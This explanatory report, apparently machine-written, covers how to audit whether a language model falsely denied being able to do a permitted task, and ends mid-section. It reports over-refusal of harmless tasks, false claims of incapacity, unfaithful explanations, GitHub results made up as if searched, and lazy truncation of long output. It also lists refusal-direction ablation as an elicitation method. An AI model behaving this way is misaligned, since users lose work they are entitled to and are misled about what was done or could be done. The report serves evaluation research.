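# Testing whether a language model could have done a task it said it could not do

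## What a false denial is and what an audit of one has to show

A false denial is a language model's statement that it cannot do a task when the task is permitted and the model can do it. A false denial leaves the user without an answer, and it can lead an evaluator to record that the model lacks a skill it has. An audit has to establish whether the model could have done the task, because its reply alone doesn't show this.

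*Won't vs. Can't*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives a small and harmless example involving ASCII art, which is pictures made of text characters. The researchers repeatedly asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether, morality aside, it was "physically" able to draw a given subject, adding that it did not have to draw it. They changed only the subject. The model said it could draw a cat and drew one. When asked about a bomb, it said it did not have "the capability to draw pictures or create visual art using ASCII characters". It also said it could draw a mango and a person skiing, but not death or tear gas. It said it could draw a cute puppy with its tongue sticking out, but not a demonic half-starved zombie puppy.

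The paper acknowledges that its examples were chosen by hand. Each pair of requests had a pleasant and an unpleasant subject. In about three quarters of the pairs tried, the model said yes to the pleasant subject and no to the unpleasant one, and no pair was found with the answers reversed. The paper suggests that the word "physically" may have left the model unsure of its own abilities, which let the subject influence its answer. It makes no strong claim about how often Claude models behave like this, or why, and it notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not do it for ASCII art. In one of the yes answers, where the subject was two friends, the model said that it could generate ASCII art and in the next sentence that it could not create images in any way.

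Claude 3 Sonnet said it could not make ASCII art at all, so its drawing of a cat contradicts that denial. The drawing does not quite show that the model could have drawn the bomb. The cat is a matched task, meaning one that needs the same skill as the denied task but has a subject for which the model does not deny the ability. Matched tasks can still differ in difficulty. ASCII cats are common on the internet, and a model might reproduce one from memory without being able to compose a picture of something rarer. The post states that the model can make both literal and more creative drawings, but it does not include a drawing of a bomb, which an auditor would want to see.

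### "Cannot" and "should not"

A refusal is any answer that declines a request, whether the reason given is "I should not" or "I cannot". Most early catalogues of refusals dealt with harmful requests and so with "should not". *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a taxonomy of 16 categories for both kinds and labels more than 8,600 refusals from public training datasets. The "should not" categories cover grounds such as law, privacy or an instruction from the developer who deployed the model. The "cannot" categories include missing modalities (a text-only system cannot return a photograph), missing skills, requests that make no sense, and missing information, such as news from after the end of the model's training data. The categories overlap, since a request for a graphic image can both break a content rule and exceed the abilities of a text-only model.

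These labels record the grounds of a refusal as a reader finds them in the conversation. Formally, the classification is a function

c: (S, I, O) → 2^C

which takes the developer's instructions S, the conversation so far I and the model's output O, and returns a subset of the set of categories C. No attempt at the task enters into it. A true "I cannot" and a false one in the same words therefore get the same label. The definition of the skills category even takes the denial at its word, since its example is a model that declines a calculation because it knows it lacks the mathematics. Claude 3 Sonnet's answer about the bomb would land in the "cannot" branch, although the pattern across subjects looks a good deal more like "should not".

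Calling a denial false thus commits an auditor to two claims that the denial's wording cannot support: that the task was permitted, and that it was feasible, meaning that this particular model could have done it. An auditor can mostly settle permission by reading the rules of the provider and of whoever deployed the model. Suppose a shop's assistant has instructions to discuss only orders, and it tells a customer that it cannot write poems. The statement is untrue, but it does not count as a false denial because the task was not permitted there. No document settles feasibility, which depends on the model itself, so an audit checks it with a feasibility test. The rest of this report covers that test, using tasks whose permission nobody disputes, such as drawing a bomb in slashes and brackets, which does not help anyone build a real one.

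### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. Claude 3 Sonnet therefore had the same weights when it drew the cat as when it said it could not make ASCII art, and only the text it received was different.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. This is sampling, and it is why the same prompt can bring different answers on different occasions. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

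P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced. An answer that opens with "I do not actually have" will probably go on to name something the model lacks. A drawing is then unlikely, even if the model would have drawn well after a different opening.

The model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer as it turns the incoming text into probabilities. Unlike the weights, its activations change with each prompt. A researcher who has a copy of the model can read and alter the activations while the model runs.

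Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it picks up most of its knowledge and many of its skills. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. According to von Recum and colleagues, developers fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and answers, then adjust it further based on which of several answers people or other models prefer. When people supply the preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the example answers are refusals, and models learn to refuse in this phase. A false denial could arise if post-training taught a model to say "I cannot" in response to a task that its weights still support. This account is plausible, but researchers have only begun to test it.

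Elicitation is any change to a model's input, activations or weights that aims to bring out a skill the model already has. An auditor can put worked examples in the prompt, write the first words of the answer, alter the activations during the run, or train the weights a little further. Further training complicates the audit because the model that then performs the task has slightly different weights from the model that said it could not.

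### How common false denials are

There is little evidence on how often models falsely deny an ability. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count of the reasons models give for refusing, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Among the refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% claimed a lack of capacity. The 1% is not a rate of false denials, because the prompts were openly harmful rather than permitted requests, and nobody tested whether the claims of incapacity were true.

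The evidence on denials of permitted tasks is mostly case studies. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) coded a single 86-turn dialogue in Korean between Lee and a commercial model, which is given a pseudonym. The model analysed the Korean market for recruitment software in some depth and judged other companies freely. When asked about its own provider, it said that it had no access to internal documents or that the function was not available. Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which an animal or person stops trying after repeated events it could not control.

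The recruitment analysis is a poor matched task. Judging whether a startup can succeed in a public market is different from judging whether a provider trains its model to push a paid product, which may really need internal documents. Lee also used what the paper calls a high-pressure strategy, pointing out contradictions and pressing the model to account for them. The model's later admission that its behaviour was "an obvious inconsistency" is therefore weak evidence, because a model under that kind of pressure may simply agree. Lee explicitly makes no claim about cause or generality and leaves prevalence to later work.

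Lee's paper also contains a small formula that shows, perhaps without meaning to, why a feasibility test has to stand on its own. It writes the tendency to refuse as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C)))

where A is the pressure from alignment training, C is the model's competence at the task and β sets how sharply the tendency responds. Lee offers A and C as descriptive coordinates and does not claim that they correspond to anything inside the model. Only the difference A − C matters, so a competent model under strong pressure and an incompetent one under weak pressure refuse equally often. Counting refusals cannot tell them apart. An auditor needs some separate measurement of C.

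*The Ratchet Effect* (Warzecha, 2026) makes the broader claim that RLHF trains models to disavow abilities they acquired in pre-training wherever human raters penalise direct expression. Its small pilot study used two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and a version of the Llama model without alignment training as a control. Warzecha compared how far the models' descriptions of themselves moved under prompts that corrected them towards denying experience and prompts that permitted them to speak of it. The shift towards denial was larger by factors of 2.96 and 6.89 in the ordinary models, above the threshold of 2.0 that Warzecha had set in advance, and the control showed no such asymmetry. This is some evidence that training shapes how models describe themselves. But nobody can check a model's statements about its own experience as they could check its answer to a sum, so the pilot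 does not show whether these models deny being able to do tasks they can do.

On tasks with checkable answers, models more often overestimate their abilities than underestimate them. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave models 490 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition questions, and asked them to choose before each one whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. In a separate run, they had the models attempt every problem. All the models they tested, including members of the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to solve more problems than they got right. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, chose to attempt all 722 programming problems they were given and solved 56% and 68% of them.

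The two bodies of evidence are compatible. The mathematics result compares totals, and a model can claim too much overall while denying that it can solve a few problems it could. The mathematics problems were also neutral in subject, whereas the denials in the ASCII example mostly involved unpleasant subjects. Still, an auditor should not start by assuming that an "I cannot" is false. On the evidence so far, models are more prone to claim too much than too little, and some denials will be accurate.

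### Why asking the model settles nothing

The simplest check is to ask the model, perhaps more carefully, whether it can do the task, but its answer may not be informative. Qwen3-1.7B solves 56% of the programming problems but answers yes to every one, so a yes leaves the estimated chance that it can solve a given problem at 56%. A no is informative only if the model gives it more often when it lacks the skill than when it has it. This can't be assumed, because Claude 3 Sonnet's answer about ASCII art changed with the subject of the picture while its weights stayed the same.

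Most models predict their own success better than Qwen, which always said yes, but still not well enough. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would succeed at each of 1,140 Python tasks and then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve than to the ones they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling these tasks apart, although successive Claude models improved. Seeing the results of earlier attempts helped only partly. In a further experiment, models were given a series of tasks, about half of which they could solve, and were shown how their earlier attempts had gone. After eight tasks, all of them still predicted success more than half the time.

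Training can make these reports more accurate. Yang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct decisions about which mathematics problems to attempt, and its decisions then matched its measured ability 87.8% of the time, with no loss of skill. That would help in deciding when to call a stronger system, but roughly one decision in eight was still wrong, and an auditor examining a single denial could not tell whether it was one of them. Training also changes the model under audit. When the same researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the labels "solve" and "delegate" alone, it kept only 13% of its original accuracy in mathematics.

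The reason a model gives for a denial is no more reliable than the denial itself. Anthropic treats its examples as cases of unfaithful explanation, in which the reason a model gives misrepresents what caused the answer. A failed demonstration can also mislead. During tests of an early Claude version that could operate a computer, one of the post's authors had spent hours watching fresh copies browse Wikipedia and edit spreadsheets. When the author asked another copy to find photographs of them on the web, it replied that it could not access the internet. Asked what would happen if it clicked on the Firefox icon, the model offered to show, but clicked on the text editor next to the icon. That session alone suggests that the model could not open a browser, and only the earlier sessions show that it could.

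A feasibility test therefore has to rest on finished work that somebody can check without consulting the model, such as a recognisable drawing or a program that passes its tests. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or announce compliance and then don't do it, so they scored only what each answer delivered. An auditor has to do the same, and also show that the skill came from the model's weights and not from the auditor's help. For example, if the auditor pastes a finished drawing of a bomb into the prompt and gets the same drawing back, the test shows only that the model can copy.

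## When a model counts as able to do a task

To show that a model could have done a task it denied being able to do, an auditor first has to define "could." A probability above zero of giving a successful answer is too weak a standard to distinguish false denials from true ones, because nearly every language model meets it for nearly every task.

The last step of the computation explains why. The model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

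p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, gets a nonzero probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *The Invisible Leash?* that this holds only for texts that the generation rules permit. Sampling software often sets the probability of the least likely tokens to zero.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) conclude that very few claims of ability are true of UNIFORM, an imagined model that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random with equal probability. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ probability of producing a particular 40-token drawing of a bomb. It would count as able to draw a bomb, prove theorems and translate Korean if ability required only a probability above zero.

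### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a stricter notion called accessible support, which is the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice within a stated budget of sampling and search. They devised it for a dispute about whether post-training gives models new skills or makes existing ones show up more often. An auditor faces the same question whenever some method gets a model to do a task it said it could not do. Li and Liu offer no single way to measure accessible support. It depends on the model, the sampling method, the scoring and the computing budget, so a claim about it has to state all four.

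Stable behaviour appears under ordinary sampling. Claude 3 Sonnet's cat probably belongs here. Training on examples of such behaviour mostly makes it steadier.

If a model can do a task but rarely does, a single answer will seldom show the ability, but many answers will. Wu and colleagues gave a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles. It solved 12% of them on the first try and all of them when it had 2,048 tries at each. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, it solved 96% on the first try. The model could already solve the puzzles before this training, though the jump from 12% to 96% alone might suggest that the training taught it how.

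Behaviour behind barriers requires a series of steps that are each unlikely or unstable. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion tries. If somebody checks each step and keeps the correct ones, the model needs only about a hundred tries at individual steps. Li and Liu regard this as discovery, because the checking changes how the model reaches an answer. An auditor who helps in this way has contributed to the model's success.

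*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives experimental evidence that a model can have the parts of a skill without having the whole. Qu tested three small language models on artificial tasks. Models that performed every component operation reliably could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of teaching on how to combine the operations, complete solutions appeared, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. Matched tasks call for the same caution, because a model that can draw a circle and a fuse separately may still be unable to combine them into a drawing of a bomb.

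Unsupported behaviour has zero probability under the model. Sampling never produces it, so there is nothing to reward, and only new data, tools or other outside information can help. Almost no behaviour of a language model is strictly unsupported, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and Li and Liu present this regime as a limiting case. Qu points out that a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. After a run of failures, an auditor can therefore report only that the model did not produce the behaviour within the sampling budget.

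### Reweighting and where it breaks down

Li and Liu support the distinction with a formula that has the form of free energy in physics. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x. Let E(x,y) be an "energy", which is low for the answers that the training favours. The new distribution q should favour low-energy answers without moving far from p₀, so it minimises

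F(q) = E_q[E(x,y)] + β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average energy of the answers drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is

q*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(−E(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to one. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor that depends on how much the training favours it. Wu and colleagues work through a small case in which a model gives a right answer 10% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time. Multiplying the weight of the right answer by nine brings the two level. The model had the right answer all along and now gives it more often.

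If a model draws a bomb in 2% of its answers and denies the ability in the other 98%, denials are 49 times as common as drawings. Making the two equally common requires boosting drawings relative to denials by a factor of 49, which takes an energy advantage of about 3.9β. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion needs about 28β to match a common one. The required advantage grows without limit as p₀ approaches zero. At zero, the formula breaks down and post-training has nothing to amplify, because no finite factor can raise a probability of zero. Li and Liu treat this as the boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one.

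The mathematics gives no sharp boundary between accessible and inaccessible answers. The effort needed to get an answer rises smoothly as its probability falls from 2% to one in a trillion, so someone has to set the cutoff by choosing a budget. Li and Liu also limit the formula to updates that stay close to the original model, and they do not claim that real training converges to the solution it describes.

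### How many tries

If each answer succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k answers is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of at least one success in k tries is one minus the chance that all k fail. If the chance of success on each try is p = 0.02, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. With 149 tries it passes 95%. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that the result approaches one for any p above zero as k grows. With no limit on the number of tries, the test is therefore the same one that UNIFORM passes.

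When a model fails all n attempts at a task, Wu and colleagues put the upper 95% confidence bound on its success rate, p, at 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 100 failures the bound is just under 3%, so the model could still have a success rate of 2%. After 8,192 failures the bound is about one in 2,700.

Whether success at 2% should count as ability depends partly on how easy the task is to guess. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 tries at each problem, the model got every one right. Random guessing among 30 values would succeed at least once in 100 tries about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the model that draws bombs. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves multiple-choice tests out of its repeated-sampling comparison for this reason. A recognisable drawing can't be picked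 from a short list of answers, so two good drawings in 100 tries are much better evidence of skill than two correct guesses in 100.

A single success is weak evidence of ability, even on a task that is hard to guess. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looks at 265 problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. After further training, the model got at least one correct answer on 70 of them but two or more on only 27. Some of the 70 may be due to sampling luck, since a model with a small chance of solving a problem can fail every attempt in one run and succeed once in the next.

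Another approach is to set a minimum success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of a task only if its success probability exceeds a set threshold, and as incapable if the probability is negligible. Tasks in between are left undecided. Dragoi and colleagues instead report how many problems a model solves at each level of reliability. The apparent ability of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct depends heavily on the level chosen. On five sets of unfamiliar mathematics problems, it solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its tries, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths.

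A model that succeeds 2% of the time is no use to a user who will see one answer, and "I can't do this reliably" would be an honest reply. An audit of the flat statement "I cannot" tests whether the model can do the task at all. If the 2% rate holds up when the test is repeated and guessing cannot explain it, the model has some ability to do the task. The auditor should report the success rate and the number of tries with that finding.

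### What the model would do if it tried

The same 2% can arise in two very different ways, because the success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

If a model is asked for a drawing 100 times, says it can't draw 98 times and draws well the other two times, its success rate is 2%. A model that attempts all 100 drawings and botches 98 has the same success rate. But the first model seems able to draw, while the second mostly can't.

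Harding and Sharadin build their account of capability on the second factor. They adapt an old idea from the philosophy of action, that people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. On their version, a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the sampling method. They use "trying" only as shorthand for producing such an output, and take no position on whether models try in any richer sense.

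They also offer a test of whether an output is an attempt. The output should change when the request changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is adding 23 + 34 will answer 57, and its answer should change if 24 replaces 23, but not if the request is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer will stay at 57 when the numbers change, so the model isn't adding. A model that copies a bomb pasted into the prompt also fails the test, because it will still return the bomb when the request changes to a teapot.

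In this evaluation procedure, the evaluator sends many requests under several sets of background conditions, discards outputs that are not attempts, and counts successes among the rest. The evaluator would discard Claude 3 Sonnet's denials. The model denied being able to draw a bomb, death and tear gas in almost the same words, so the subject hardly affected what it wrote. On this account, a denial is not an attempt and doesn't count against the ability.

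If a model says every time that it cannot do a task, there are no attempts to count, and so no evidence for or against "if it tried, it would succeed." Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which training works so well that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt a task. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet the conditional might still be true. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether it has a definite truth value here. One fix they consider is to require that some suitable action be practically available to the model, which they measure by the probability of the outputs that would count as that action. This requirement brings back accessible support, since an attempt that the model would make once in a trillion answers is hardly available to it.

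They also warn that a handful of attempts is weak evidence, which applies to a model that draws in two of every hundred answers. The auditor needs a way to get the model to attempt the task more often without giving it the skill.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model can have a skill before ordinary requests reliably bring it out, at least in very simple models. The researchers trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. With ordinary requests, some of five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others failed. When the researchers altered the activations or exaggerated the colour in the request, the models succeeded consistently from about 6,000 steps. Neither method worked before then, which suggests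 that the methods revealed the skill rather than supplied it. Park and colleagues only hypothesise that generative models in general follow the same pattern.

### Scoring success against the world

A model's willingness to attempt a task does not show that it can do it. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no internet access, to search for the top repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code in collections called repositories. When asked about "delicious fish", the model produced a list of repositories with web addresses and descriptions, but when asked about "rotten fish", it apologised and said that it could not search GitHub directly. It also listed repositories for robins singing but not for robins fighting. As with the ASCII art, Anthropic chose the examples by hand, and not every pair of subjects produced this difference.

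The denial here is accurate, unlike in the ASCII case, where the denial was suspect. The lists are misleading because the model had not looked anything up. An auditor who treated willingness as ability would wrongly conclude that the model could search for delicious fish and had falsely denied being able to search for rotten fish.

Harding and Sharadin's test does not fully catch this either if the auditor varies only the request, because the model's list changes with the subject, as the results of a real search would. But if a new repository on fish became the most popular one overnight, a real search would find it, and the model's list would stay the same. The auditor has to check on GitHub whether the addresses open, whether the contents match the descriptions, and whether the repositories rank at the top that day.

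Anthropic suggests that the model may have read "search" as "search the repositories it remembers". That is a different task, and the model might well be able to do it for both rotten fish and delicious fish. "I cannot search GitHub" would then be true, but it would let the model avoid a task it could have done. The auditor should write down the task and its success condition before looking at any answers, because otherwise the verdict will depend on which reading of the task suits the result.

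### What the weights can do and what the tools allow

Haiku could not have searched the live site under any prompt, because it had no connection to the site. With a search tool, the same weights might have done so easily. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights and treat the software around it as part of the background conditions. They distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in a particular deployment. If a filter blocks every answer of a certain kind before the user sees it, the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers, but the system of model and filter lacks that ability. A search tool instead gives the system an ability that the weights alone lack.

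An ability claim can therefore be true of a model's weights but false of its deployment, or the reverse. Drawing in ASCII needs only text, so the weights largely determine whether Claude 3 Sonnet's denial was false. The copy of Claude that said it could not access the internet was making a claim about its deployment, which had a browser on the screen.

The auditor should run the feasibility test with the tools the model had when it said it could not do the task. A success with an added browser or calculator shows what a different system can do, so the original "I cannot" may still have been true. When the surrounding software becomes very elaborate, Harding and Sharadin think it appropriate to treat the model and software together as a new model.

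### The methods in order of how much they change

The methods of elicitation differ in how far they take the auditor from the model that made the denial.

| What the auditor changes | Method | What the auditor might supply by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Rewording the request, sampling again, few-shot examples | The answer itself, or a pattern to copy |
| Forced output | Prefilling the start of the answer | The first steps of the solution |
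| Activations | Ablating the refusal direction | A change in behaviour unrelated to refusal |
| Weights | Light fine-tuning | The skill |

Sampling again is the mildest intervention because it changes neither the model nor the prompt. Few-shot examples change only what the model reads. Prefilling starts the answer with words the model might never have chosen, but the same weights still compute everything that follows. Ablation changes the computation as it runs, without altering the stored weights. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a second model, but accept its success as indirect evidence about the original if the training needed very little computation. Excess description length, which measures how much generalisable information the training added, makes "very little" more precise.

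The order is only a rough guide to risk, because a prompt with a complete worked solution may supply far more of the skill than removing a single direction from the activations would. Each method therefore needs a control that shows what the help achieves by itself. It still makes sense for an auditor to start with the input and move down the table only when the milder methods fail, since success with the original weights and an uninformative prompt leaves the fewest other explanations.

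## Rewording, resampling and few-shot examples

Sending the same request again sometimes overturns a denial, because some refusals change from one sample to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared answers to the same prompts under five random seeds, which are starting values for the software's random choices. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, still got a refusal under one seed and an answer under another. Rounding differences in the hardware probably explain some of these reversals, and scoring errors explain some of the others, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5. At temperature 1, where the software follows the model's own probabilities, the share rose to between 12% and 24%, but the models still refused most prompts consistently.

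*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts got at least one real answer in four samples. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of a refusal, the model would refuse all four times on only about one prompt in a thousand. It did so on 9% of them, and those prompts account for about half of all its refusals. Resampling therefore does little for the prompts a model refuses most consistently. An auditor who uses the formula for repeated tries needs the success rate on the denied request itself, since an average over many requests can be far off.

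### Changing the words but not the task

A model may keep saying it cannot do a task, even when resampled, because of a single word in the request. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) collected 340 harmless prompts containing alarming words. One asks how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and Qwen2-VL fully refused 40% of the prompts of that type. The researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output, to find the word behind a refusal, then had a language model rewrite the request without it. Across four Llama models, the rewriting raised compliance with harmless prompts from between 86.8% and 94.0% to between 96.8% and 98.7%. Telling the model to ignore the word helped less.

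These figures measure how often the model complied, not whether its answers were right. One type of prompt asks for private details of fictional people, and the researchers class "I don't know Harry Potter's passport number" as a partial refusal, even though it is true. If a rewording gets the model to give a number, the model has made that number up.

A paraphrase can also give away part of the task. "Draw an explosive device" asks for the same picture as "draw a bomb", but "draw a black ball with a burning string on top" tells the model what to put in it. The auditor can check for this on a matched task, such as drawing a cat. If the model draws better cats when the prompt mentions whiskers and pointed ears, the bomb description is helping it draw as well as avoiding the alarming word. Some requests have to include the word, such as another prompt in the collection that asks for a Spanish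 translation of the sentence "How to make a bomb".

### Telling the model to continue

Goedecke's blog post *The refusal problem in large language models* describes asking GPT-4o for the number of letters in the French name of every integer from 0 to 1,000. The model said this was too much output, or offered a few representative cases. It handled ten or twenty numbers without trouble, and it reached 1,000 in blocks of twenty when the user answered each block with "continue". The full list of 1,001 entries takes fifty such messages.

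Goedecke concludes that a user who types "continue" is not helping the model to reason, which seems right, because the word supplies no French, letter counts or corrections. But it does change the task, because the model can stop after twenty lines instead of writing one long answer. The earlier blocks also stay in the conversation, where they show the model the format and how far it has got. By the start of the fourth block, the model has sixty lines of its own work to imitate, as well as the worked line for the number 5 in the original request.

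Earlier items don't always help. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.18 on a set of mental imagery tasks when the earlier tasks stayed in view and 3.11 when each began in a new conversation, a difference well within chance. An auditor can test whether the earlier blocks of French numbers helped by asking for 401 to 420 in a new conversation. If the model does as well there, it didn't need the earlier blocks.

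The blocks show that GPT-4o could do the counting, but not that it could have printed all 1,001 lines in one answer. A claim that it couldn't might be true, though there are some reasons to doubt it. Goedecke notes that models will readily write the same amount of English prose. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-4o listing five challenges when the user had asked for eight to ten, which no length limit explains. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of long outputs, includes cases in which models cite excessive length or platform constraints and then write little or nothing, and it attributes these failures to something other than inherent limits. A complete list in a single answer would still be the direct test.

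Somebody also has to check the lines. Goedecke reports no error count but says the model eventually gives all the right data. If each line had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect list would be about one in 23,000. If each line had a 99.9% chance, it would be 37%. The auditor has to decide beforehand how many errors to allow and whether the hyphen in "quatre-vingts" counts as a letter.

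### How few-shot examples work

Few-shot examples are worked examples placed in the prompt before the request. Each one pairs a request xᵢ with an answer yᵢ. After k pairs comes the real request x, and the model computes

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

The activations for the new request now also depend on the examples. Researchers call the resulting change in behaviour in-context learning, though they disagree about whether it is learning in the usual sense.

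A long line of work, which *Beyond Prediction* (2026) continues, treats the examples as evidence about which task the text calls for. Write E for the examples and t for a possible task. Then

P(y | E, x) = Σₜ P(y | x, t) · P(t | E, x)

The first factor is the probability of the answer given task t, and the second is the probability that t is the task at hand. On this view, the examples can work entirely by changing the second factor, without changing the model's skill at any task.

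Suppose a model asked to draw a bomb treats the request as part of a conversation in which the assistant declines, with odds of 98 to 2 against drawing. Suppose too that each example of an assistant accepting an odd request is ten times as likely to appear in a conversation where the assistant draws as in one where it declines (the figure is invented). Two examples would bring the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of drawing, and three to about 20 to 1, without making the drawings any better.

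An auditor can write few-shot examples for two purposes. Acceptance examples show an assistant taking on unrelated requests, such as writing a haiku or converting miles to kilometres. If the denied task is drawing a bomb, these examples can remove the denial, but they contain nothing about drawing. Solution examples show finished answers to the same kind of task, for instance three drawings of grenades before the request for a bomb. These might also remove the denial, but they might teach the model how to draw the bomb.

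*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows how much unrelated examples can change a model's willingness to comply. The researchers put three ordinary exchanges in the prompt, along with two in which the assistant turned down a harmful request. In one version the assistant stated its refusal and then gave its reasons, and in the other it gave only the reasons. They then sent harmless requests that looked harmful. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 52% of one set after the first version and 81% after the second. Neither version showed how to do any of the harmless tasks, so the 29-point difference came from the wording of the two refusals. An earlier "I cannot" left in the conversation may likewise act as an example of denying ability, which is a reason to run each test in a new conversation.

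### Recognising a task or learning it

An auditor could use solution examples freely if they only helped a model recognise a task it already knew. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence that this is mostly what they do. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, accuracy generally fell by no more than 5 points. It should have fallen much further if the models were learning from how inputs were paired with labels.

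Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues take this as support for "task location", the idea that examples help a model locate an ability it acquired in pre-training. They also report exceptions, the largest of which was a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial sentences. They did not test open-ended generation.

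Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two processes that ordinary examples mix together. In task recognition, the model works out from the examples which known task is wanted. It would make the same prediction if it saw the inputs and the labels without knowing which belonged to which:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from the pairs themselves. The researchers isolated recognition by using random labels, as Min and colleagues had. For learning, they removed all instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next. They ran both versions on 16 datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families.

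Recognition appeared even in the smallest models. With eight randomly labelled examples, a GPT-3 model of 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance, but larger models and more examples brought little further gain. Learning, however, increased with both model size and the number of examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with real labels. A big enough model does learn from the pairs, which qualifies the finding of Min and colleagues, whose experiments mostly used smaller models.

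One objection to the symbol test is that the reviews were still readable English, so a model could recognise sentiment analysis and then only had to work out which symbol meant "positive". Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, scrambled the inputs instead. In one version, a fixed code replaced each chosen word with another, so that "school" always became "apple". In the other, the replacement changed at random each time, so there was no code to learn. Any advantage with the fixed code over the random version has to come from the examples in the prompt.

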